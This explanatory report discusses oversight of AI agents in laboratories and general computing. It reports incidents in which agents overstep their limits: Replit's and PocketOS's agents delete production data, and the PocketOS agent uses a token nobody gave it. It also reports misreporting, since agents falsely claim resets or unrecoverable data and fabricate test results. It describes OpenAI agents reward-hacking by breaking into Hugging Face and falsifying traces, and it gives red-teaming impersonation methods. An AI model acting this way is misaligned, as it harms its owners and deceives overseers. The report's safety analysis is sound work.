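Refusals can also weaken when developers turn a model into an agent. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found that the same base model complied more often with openly harmful chemistry requests inside some scientific scaffolds, while other scaffolds made little or no difference.

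### From test scores to accident rates

None of these studies measured how often agents cause accidents in working laboratories. A test score can't supply that number, because it covers only one of the things that an accident depends on. Roughly:

accidents per step = chance of a hazard × chance that the agent misses it × chance that other safeguards miss it

The same test score could correspond to accident rates that differ by a factor of 5,000, as an example with invented figures shows. An agent that misses 30% of hazards would cause about three accidents per million steps in a laboratory where a hazard arises in one step out of 1,000 and other safeguards catch 99% of the agent's misses. The same agent would cause 15,000 accidents per million steps in a laboratory where a hazard arises in one step out of ten and the safeguards catch only half of its misses.

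Even the 30% is hard to estimate from a benchmark. Test scenarios are full of hazards, which gives a model good reason to look for them. In a real laboratory, thousands of uneventful steps may come before a hazardous one. An agent may also miss a hazard in its written plan but stop when an instrument reports an error, or describe a hazard correctly and still knock over a bottle.

A poor score is more informative than a good one, because a model that scores well may still fail to check the waste container when it acts as an agent. A model that underestimates a third of serious hazards in a test should not be the only safety check on a plan before a robot carries it out.

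Laboratories could start to fill the gap by counting near misses, such as commands that the software blocked or a person stopped, along with the total number of steps. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so laboratories would have useful figures sooner, without anyone having to get hurt first. The counts would leave out hazards that neither the software nor the staff noticed, so someone would also need to inspect a random sample of runs in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

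## General-purpose agents with access to email, files and servers

Accidents with agents are better documented on ordinary computers than in laboratories. In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted two companies' live databases, and hundreds of agents taking a test broke into a third company's systems. General-purpose agents like these can run almost any command a person could type, so their intended domain is much harder to define than that of an agent built for one microscope.

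In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents email accounts, files and servers, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to make the agents fail.

### OpenClaw and its intended domain

All six agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) dates its release to November 2025. *Open season* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it had two million weekly users by February 2026.

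The owner installs OpenClaw on a computer, picks a base model and talks to the agent through a messaging app. When a message arrives, OpenClaw sends it to the base model along with text files containing the agent's instructions and a profile of its owner. The model's most powerful tool is the shell, which runs typed commands and can install programs and move or delete files. The agent can also edit its own instruction files. Every 30 minutes, a timer prompts it to work through a checklist, even if nobody has sent a message.

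OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defines the intended domain as one agent serving one person, or a team whose members trust each other, because everyone who can message the agent can use its tools. By default, an agent with a single trusted owner runs commands without asking for approval. According to the guidance, most failures are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

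### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues deliberately studied agents outside this domain. Each agent had a virtual machine (a simulated computer on a remote server), an email account and access to Discord, a chat service it shared with several people and other agents. It had unrestricted shell access, sometimes with administrator rights, and nobody had to approve its actions. Four agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it, but other people could also message it for two weeks in February 2026.

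The researchers acknowledge that OpenClaw's guidance warns against giving untrusted people this access. Their results therefore apply less to an assistant that only its owner can reach. But an assistant that reads email receives text from strangers even if only its owner can chat with it, and a company could easily connect one to a shared chat channel.

The agents acted less independently than their permissions allowed. They rarely scheduled work for themselves and often asked for detailed instructions. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop.

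### Ten harmful cases and six defensive ones

On their website, Shapira and colleagues divide the 16 case studies into ten vulnerabilities and six safety behaviours. The division is rough. In one vulnerability, Moonshot AI's service, rather than the agent, cut off replies about politically sensitive subjects. In another, a researcher overloaded an email server with about ten messages that had large attachments, an attack that might well have worked without an agent. One safety behaviour is an agent teaching another to download research papers.

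The ten failures out of 16 also don't measure how often agents with this set-up would fail in normal use. The researchers chose what to try, often changed their approach when it failed, and didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them tried to pass as an agent's owner before one found a way. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, and a single example is enough for that.

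### An agent that disabled its email to protect a secret

Natalie Shapira asked Ash, an agent belonging to Chris Wendler, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed that the secret existed, and Shapira asked it to delete the email containing the password.

Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It looked for alternatives and suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Shapira approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then deleted the email setup on its own machine and reported that it had reset the account.

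Ash had deleted only the local email software, so the message was still on the provider's server and Wendler could see it in the mailbox. Ash had lost its access to email, and Wendler had to reinstall software that had taken a long time to get working.

Ash had confused the local program with the mailbox. It had also asked the wrong person for permission. Shapira had no authority over Wendler's email, and Wendler didn't know about the request. Asking for human approval, even twice, protects an account's owner only if the agent asks that owner.

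The false report could have done more damage than the deletion. If the password had been real, Shapira might have kept using it, believing the email was gone. Anthropic's distinction between the trace and the outcome applies here, because someone had to check the mailbox to find out what had happened.

### Private details in a forwarded email

Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner. The researchers planted emails containing an invented social security number, bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the social security number, but when he asked for the full emails, it provided them with all the private details.

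The details were fictional, so nobody was harmed. If they had been real, the owner could have faced identity theft and would have had no way to take the information back.

Jarvis seems to have recognised the danger when the request named the sensitive number, but not when the number was inside a file. Similarly, a lab agent might know not to mix acid with bleach but fail to check what a waste container holds. More basically, Jarvis didn't establish whether this person should be reading the owner's email at all. Ash made the same mistake when it gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

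### A stranger using the owner's name

In a third case, a researcher changed their display name on Discord to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where Ash had already turned this person down, it noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof. At the researcher's request, it wiped the files that held its memory and operating instructions, changed its own name and reassigned administrator access.

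Ash could evidently check an ID, since it had done so in the first channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to the instructions that the agent reads in every channel. It would be safer still to have ordinary software check the ID before the agent could carry out a sensitive command. The agent would then not have to remember to do it, and nobody could persuade it to skip the check.

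Shapira and colleagues argue that part of the problem is fundamental, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and so can't reliably identify who has the right to give it orders. This is a good argument against relying on the model to check authority, but the scaffold has a record of which account sent each message and can restrict what other accounts may request.

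An identity check helps less when the owner asks the agent to read something another person wrote, because the request is genuine but the document may contain instructions. In one case study, the agent Ash agreed to follow rules in a document that a non-owner could still edit. The non-owner later added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the chat server, including Shapira.

### What the agents refused

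The same agents refused some harmful requests. Ash rejected more than 14 variations on a set of disguised or official-looking commands and refused to forge the sender of an email. After disclosing the private emails, Jarvis refused to alter them on the server, even under pressure.

The agents mostly refused requests that looked like attacks and complied with those that looked like ordinary office tasks. This affects the risk of accidents as well as attacks, because accidents usually start with an ordinary request.

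Some of the refusals also rested on weak reasoning. A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor controlled his Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, and an impostor controlling that account would also have answered. In another case, Doug warned Mira about a suspicious request, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. The researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

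Ash also left programs running that nobody needed. In a test of whether agents would get stuck in loops, a researcher asked it to keep checking a file for changes. Ash started two programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that the programs would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it didn't stop the two it had started.

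Shapira and colleagues explain this using a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task, while one at level 3 can also recognise when a task exceeds its abilities and hand over to a person. They judge that OpenClaw agents take actions suited to level 4 with an understanding closer to level 2. Newer base models may have narrowed this gap, but a better model would not remove the permissions or the lack of identity checks, which come from the set-up.

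### Replit: a deleted database and a false account

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. On the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reports, he found that the agent had deleted a live company database with no attacker involved.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also declared a freeze on changes. SFist (2025) adds that the agent had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

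Developers usually keep the production database, which holds live data, separate from the development database they use for building and testing. Replit's agent was working in development but could still reach the production data. The freeze was only text in a conversation, so no software stopped the agent from breaking it.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin later wrote that the rollback had worked, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. According to the AI Incident Database, the false claim delayed the recovery, and the agent also produced fake data and fabricated test results.

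The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These phrases, which news reports emphasized, are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake can write a plausible apology whether or not the apology describes the cause. The same agent had just been wrong about whether a backup existed, which was much easier to check.

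Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. Separating the databases is the most important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

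### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete a database and its backups

A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Crane, published a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. According to Botcrawl, it searched files unrelated to the task and found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

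PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of bad software, quotes Crane as saying that the company had no warning that the token could also delete its data. The site questions why PocketOS stored the token in its code.

Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, gives the same main facts. Railway's system checked that the token was valid and then carried out the command, as it would have for any automated script. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those commands.

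Railway recovered the data after a disruption that lasted 30 hours by Crane's timeline, 6abc reports. According to TechSpot, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. That seems fair regarding the size of the damage, since a faulty script or a tired engineer could have sent the same command. But the agent also went looking for a token that nobody had given it, which a script would not have done.

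### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

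OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though earlier accounts had suggested only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

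The attackers made up about 58% of the agents on the board but a small minority of all the agents, at most 3.5% if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. The agents on the board were not a typical sample, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The test's developers had not intended this.

OpenAI initially reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. This is reward hacking on a much larger scale than when The AI Scientist edited its time limit.

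Hundreds of agents attacked a real company, partly to get around a check they expected the scoring software to run on how they had obtained each answer. METR believes OpenAI had never set up this check. The agents' traces show that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

The agents also organised themselves. One agent sent others about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that put their own scores at risk to gain information for the group. Evaluating one agent at a time would not have revealed this behaviour.

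METR's evidence has some limitations. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own traces, and roughly 7% of the traces METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. METR relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis because there was too much material for people to read, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, nothing it removed was important to the conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

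METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI has introduced new safeguards, and regulators have begun to respond.

### Four ways in which the agents caused harm

Excess permissions, unclear authority, irreversible actions and the pursuit of goals beyond the assigned task contributed to these incidents in different combinations.

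| Case | What the agent could do | Who wanted the action | Could people undo it? | Did the agent go beyond its task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's email | Delete its owner's email software | A non-owner | Yes, by reinstalling the software | No |
| Jarvis's emails | Share the whole mailbox with anyone | A non-owner | No | No |
| Replit | Reach live data from development | Nobody, and the user had forbidden changes | Yes | Yes |
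| PocketOS | Delete data with a token meant for web domains | Nobody | Yes, with the hosting company's help | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Communicate and reach outside systems | Nobody at OpenAI | No, since a break-in can't be undone | Yes |

Excess permissions appear in every case and are probably the easiest problem to fix. If the PocketOS token had worked only for web domains, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent decided. But some dangerous permissions are necessary. Jarvis had to read the mailbox to manage it, just as AILA had to move the microscope's tip to take an image. The software has to restrict when, or for whom, the agent uses such permissions.

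Unclear authority explains the OpenClaw failures but not the deleted databases. Nobody impersonated Lemkin or Crane, so even a perfect identity check would not have prevented the deletions.

The harm from a mistake depended largely on whether people could undo the action. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a good safeguard because deleting data is rarely urgent. There is no equivalent safeguard for a disclosed email, since the recipient has already read it. Many laboratory actions, such as dispensing liquids with AutoLabs' robot, are just as permanent.

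Pursuing a goal beyond the task is the hardest of the four to prevent, because the agent may look for access that nobody meant to give it. At PocketOS and OpenAI, as with The AI Scientist's time limit, this began when an agent couldn't complete its task. Developers could therefore give agents an approved way to report that a task is blocked, and score them well for reporting an impossible task. Instructing agents to stop and explain is unlikely to be enough, since many of Vaid's agents cheated despite that instruction.

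## What each form of oversight catches and costs

Laboratories and software companies have five main safeguards against an agent's mistakes. A person can approve actions before the agent takes them, hard limits can block some actions, software can check the plan, a monitor can watch the run and stop it, and someone can check the results afterwards.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
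|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval before an action | Steps that look wrong or that nobody requested | Errors buried in long files or unclear prompts, and anything a reviewer approves without reading | Waiting time and expert attention |
| Hard limits | Every action outside the limits, whatever the agent's reason for it | Wrong actions inside the limits | Engineering work, and some useful actions blocked |
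| Automated check of a plan | Impossible steps and known hazards | Anything the rules or the simulation leave out | Writing and updating the rules |
| Monitoring with a stop control | Trouble that builds up over many steps | Harm that happens faster than the response | Extra computing and staff on call |
| Checking results afterwards | Wrong conclusions and wrong products | Harm already done | Expert time, and a delay before anyone can use the results |

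The stock solution that AutoLabs misread shows why a laboratory may need more than one form of oversight. A chemist approving the procedure might notice that 1 µL is too little, but could easily overlook it in a long list. A volume limit would allow that amount. An automated check would catch the mistake only if the software had a record of the bottle's contents, and the robot's work would show up as normal operation on a monitor. A chemical analysis of the samples would reveal the mistake, but only after the robot had used up the materials.

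### The case for asking a person first

Human approval is the most flexible safeguard because a person can object to something no rule anticipated. According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, Stanford researcher and LabOS co-founder Le Cong recommends telling agents that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval". He compares the scientist's role to choosing a car's destination but not driving it.

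Cong's rule would work well for set procedures. AILA would have had to ask before lowering the microscope's tip, because the user had only requested a change to a setting. But the rule is an instruction to the model, and Replit's agent broke a similar instruction, so software should enforce the rule. The rule is also harder to apply in open-ended research. An agent identifying an unknown solution has no protocol to follow, so it would have to ask about almost every test.

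The main objection is that people become a bottleneck. AutoDNA's longest run took 11,382 steps. At ten seconds each, the approvals would take a person about 32 hours, spread over more than eight days and nights.

Anthropic has some evidence that approvals slow work down. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a model trained to sort commands into safe and dangerous) reviews commands instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. These users chose the mode themselves, though, so they may already have been more productive.

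### Do people read what they approve?

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention after approving many similar requests. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe to approve.

Hyrax, a software blog, reports on an Anthropic comparison in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and a classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

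The decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue can't explain most of those approvals, so asking for approval less often would not be enough to fix the problem.

Part of the explanation may be that people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports must belong to both groups). For example, a prompt may show a command that runs a script but not what the script does. Similarly, a chemist who approves a robot file by its name doesn't see what the file will make the robot do.

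People did better in a randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed each action stopped 60% of those that went beyond the task. They saw only seven such actions each, and these may have been easier to recognise than Anthropic's dangerous commands. Neither test involved laboratory staff, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for a chemist reviewing a synthesis.

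The randomised study also tested having users write their own permission rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. People seem to find it hard to foresee what an agent might do, which is a reason to have specialists rather than each user write a laboratory's limits.

Despite this evidence, requiring approval still makes sense, but only for a small number of well-presented decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. In its example, someone who sees five requests reads each one, but someone on the three-hundredth clicks "approve" out of habit. The paper's results come from a model of fatigue, not from tests with people, but the fall in Anthropic's test is consistent with them.

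Reviewing plans may be a better use of that attention. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans. This supports approving the materials and purpose of an AutoDNA experiment instead of its individual steps.

Laboratories can also measure whether their reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work gets more complex. It recommends rotating reviewers and choosing people who don't benefit from the approval. Laboratories could test attention more directly by slipping a few harmless but clearly faulty procedures into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

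A refusal does not always stop an agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that developers design agents to look for another way to do a task when a user denies permission. An agent denied the use of one heater may try another. The reviewer therefore needs a way to refuse the goal as well as the individual step.

### Hard limits

Hard limits aren't subject to fatigue, and they work whether or not the model's assumptions are correct. A token restricted to web domains would have saved PocketOS's database, and Tripathi and colleagues' motor software stopped every command that broke its rules. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* that restricting tools moves part of the safety problem out of the model's unpredictable behaviour and into ordinary software, which engineers already know how to test.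 In one of their examples, an agent can read earlier reports on a single patient but can't change the medical record without approval.

Limits on an agent's actions can miss harmful ones because many look normal. Withholding the documentation for critical microscope functions did not prevent AILA's badly timed tip movement. A limit tight enough to prevent every such action would also stop the agent from doing its job.

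Limits can also block a good solution. Cheng and colleagues' agent could not raise the voltage of its jammed motor because the researchers had disabled that control. Disabling it was probably the right decision, but it meant the agent needed help with the fault.

Hard limits can also be expensive to engineer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI moved its research onto more isolated systems, which caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Hard limits should be much less expensive for a laboratory with one narrow task, because a microscope needs far fewer restrictions than a company's research network.

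### Automated checks of a plan

Automated checks run before the experiment and use few resources once built. AutoDNA's simulation of its instrument code caught a step that would have measured an empty instrument, and Ginkgo's software rejected plates with missing controls. Ginkgo's check reduced throughput mainly by requiring GPT-5 to produce twice as many designs as the team needed.

Rule-based software runs the same checks every time, but only those its programmers included. A language model can check for a wider range of problems, but it makes mistakes of its own. AutoLabs' self-checks of calculations reduced errors but didn't eliminate them, and the model that graded plans in LABSHIELD was too lenient.

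Anthropic's classifier is the best evidence here that a model can outperform people at review, though it caught only 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. It also judged computer commands, which can be read in full, whereas the danger of a laboratory command may depend on what is in a waste container. I expect a similar classifier to do worse in a laboratory unless it also receives reliable information about the equipment and materials.

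Fixed rules and model-based checks work well together. The rules can check volumes, temperatures and incompatible chemicals, and a model can look for mismatches between the plan and the request, so a person needs to review only the doubtful cases.

### Monitoring and OpenAI's stop control

Some problems appear only over many steps. OpenAI argues that approving or blocking single actions doesn't track intent over a long run. For example, copying a file and opening a network connection may each be harmless, but together they could leak data.

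In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards for models from training to release. It divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. A detailed account appears in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report:

- During research, models train without internet access, inside several layers of isolation. OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break out, to test the barriers.
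- During internal use, staff try a model on real work. It can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring.
- After release, OpenAI adds investigations of suspicious users. Outside organisations test its most capable models before release.

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as intended) can yet prevent harm on its own. It monitors all output from its most advanced models during research and internal use.

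The stop control, Control Room, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay occurs because the servers that run a model check whether it still has permission to continue but store the answer for a short time, so the model can keep running briefly after permission is withdrawn. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. Because the control acts on those servers, it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

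Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the task. AutoDNA took a step about every 64 seconds, so the order would usually take effect within one step. It would come far too late for PocketOS's agent, which deleted the database in nine seconds, or for a successful AILA run, which took about 11 seconds.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time before the decision to stop. In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's timeline, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. At AutoDNA's pace, an agent would take about 140 steps in that time. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

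OpenAI had announced in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The September response seems to have missed that target, if the alert was in the most serious category. A faster switch for stopping a run helps only if someone is ready to use it, so a laboratory should decide in advance which alerts stop a run automatically.

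OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so the overall cost cannot be calculated.

The UK's AI Security Institute has made similar changes. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its agents acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

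OpenAI also wants written "safety cases", which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes these as an aspiration, and describes matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as hard. That seems fair, because nobody has decades of accident data for these systems.

A laboratory that rents a base model can't install Control Room on the model's servers, but it can cut the connection between the agent and the instruments. Stopping the model's output does not stop a robot that already has all its instructions, so the robot needs its own stop control.

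### Checking the results: Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix powders, heat them and identify the results. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, its developers reported making 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. The dispute that followed was about the identification step, the only one where a mistake leaves no visible mess in the lab.

In the 2023 system, models trained on published papers suggested recipes, and a separate algorithm chose what to try after a failure. The system was not a language-model agent in the present sense, because no language model ran the laboratory by calling tools in a loop.

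The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form repeating layers, and X-rays scattered from them reinforce each other only at certain angles:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle and n is a whole number. The angles of the peaks therefore give the distances between layers. They are less helpful for telling similar elements apart, because X-rays scatter from electrons, and elements such as chromium and iron have nearly the same number (24 and 26).

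Suppose a computer predicts a new compound in which chromium and iron occupy separate positions. If the robots instead make a crystal with the two metals mixed at random, its strongest peaks may appear in almost the same places as those of the predicted compound. The predicted compound should have a few extra weak peaks, but these are easy to miss in noisy data. The mixed crystal may also be a material chemists have known for years.

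Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues made this kind of argument in a 2024 critique of the paper. They also found problems in the automated analysis of the diffraction data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

The A-Lab team replied in a published correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, made three main changes:

- They reworded the claims of novelty. They say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.
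- They re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone, so the total no longer includes them.
- They removed a compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, from the discussion because the training data had included it by mistake.

The new analysis, which was peer reviewed, supports the claim that the robots usually made what the software reported, but the changed wording drops much of the original claim to have found new materials. The critics and the A-Lab team still disagree about how many identifications were sound. Another technique might yet confirm the four compounds labelled "inconclusive".

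Checking a sample of the results would have helped. If someone had re-analysed ten of the 40 patterns at random, the chance of including at least one of the four doubtful ones would have been:

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%

One doubtful pattern would have been a reason to check the rest before publication. A program could have caught the Zn2Cr3FeO8 error without an expert by comparing the list of targets with the training data before the robots started. Checking novelty takes more work, because someone has to search for known materials with the same elements and a different arrangement of atoms.

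Such checks take more work as the laboratory gets faster. The A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes experiments, and it works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. If each result takes an hour to check, one person can check about 40 a week, so a laboratory that produces 40 a day would need several people to check them, or better software.

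The A-Lab's overnight alerts catch physical problems. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the fault. This is a sensible use of people because they get a message only when something has visibly gone wrong, but a misread diffraction pattern would not trigger an alert.

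### Tang and colleagues' three-part proposal

Tang and colleagues propose safeguards for the people who build and use research agents, for the models, and for the agents' actions. They argue that controlling risk should take priority over making agents more autonomous.

Users would need training and a licence, and developers would need certification. Specialised committees would review autonomous research, as ethics boards review clinical studies. Outside auditors would see mostly anonymised data.

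Training would probably help with unfamiliar equipment. But the engineer who tested AutoLabs knew the robot well and still missed errors, and a licence doesn't protect anyone from approval fatigue. Licensing would also be hard to enforce for free software that anyone can install. Requiring a licence for access to commercial robotic laboratories would be more practical, because they already know their customers and control the equipment. The proposal doesn't specify who would issue the licences or what the test would contain, and Tang and colleagues admit that international enforcement would be difficult.

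Tang and colleagues want models trained on how experts work, step by step, and not only on what experts publish. An agent would start with low-risk tasks and gain more freedom as it met safety targets. The wide range of cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests suggests that a model's training makes a large difference. But good training is hard to verify, and Tang and colleagues point out that records of how scientists work are scarce.

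The part on agents' actions has the best support. It includes a fixed list of permitted actions, simulation before real experiments, models that criticise the agent's plans, and expert approval for critical tools. One example it gives is an agent that can read files but not write them. Evidence from motors, databases and microscopes favours restrictions of this kind.

Tang and colleagues' suggestion that a committee of experts might approve each use of a critical tool is much less practical. They accept that thorough checks slow an agent down, so they propose pre-approved responses for emergencies and longer reviews for choices with lasting effects. The principle is good, but they report no figures on the delays or on how many accidents the system would prevent.

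Their interim advice is easier to follow. Until the safeguards improve, they would limit autonomous work to well-understood, lower-risk experiments and supervise the rest more closely. The dye campaign already comes close to this, with its approved wells and fixed number of injections.

### The EU's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most advanced models to evaluate and limit the dangers of those models. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. People now disagree about whether that exclusion still applies when a model escapes from a test.

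The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about how they contain and test their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews first reported the investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

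Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing outside the Act. This argument is fairly strong for OpenAI because, according to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly involved in the break-in was an internal research model that the company did not plan to release.

One reply is that Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real company. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets out to do, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated. A better reply is that the Act's duties for the most powerful models cover risks from their development as well as their use. The Commission can therefore ask how a company develops the models it sells, though a model that never reaches the market remains the hardest case.

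*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU says its rules are sufficient, but legal experts question how far its powers extend. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December. It could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

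The Act also exempts AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. An agent like AutoLabs could qualify, but the general-purpose model inside it would not, because the model's developer also sells it for other uses. A laboratory using an exempt agent would still have to follow the ordinary rules on chemicals, biological materials and workplace safety.

### Who is responsible for an accident?

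Suppose an agent pours acid into bleach and a technician inhales the chlorine. Any of four parties might have prevented the accident: the laboratory that connected the agent to the equipment, the supervisor who approved the plan, the company that built the scaffold, or the other company that supplied the base model.

The AI Act mostly sets duties and fines, so it would not settle who compensates an injured technician. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can seek compensation from the manufacturer of a defective system. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for work, so a laboratory with a broken microscope would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

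The laboratory will usually bear much of the responsibility because it decides what the agent can access. Ngo and colleagues note that the possible harm generally grows with the permissions of the agent's tools. But a developer that advertises a check for incompatible chemicals should take responsibility if the check fails, and a model supplier should disclose failures it knows about.

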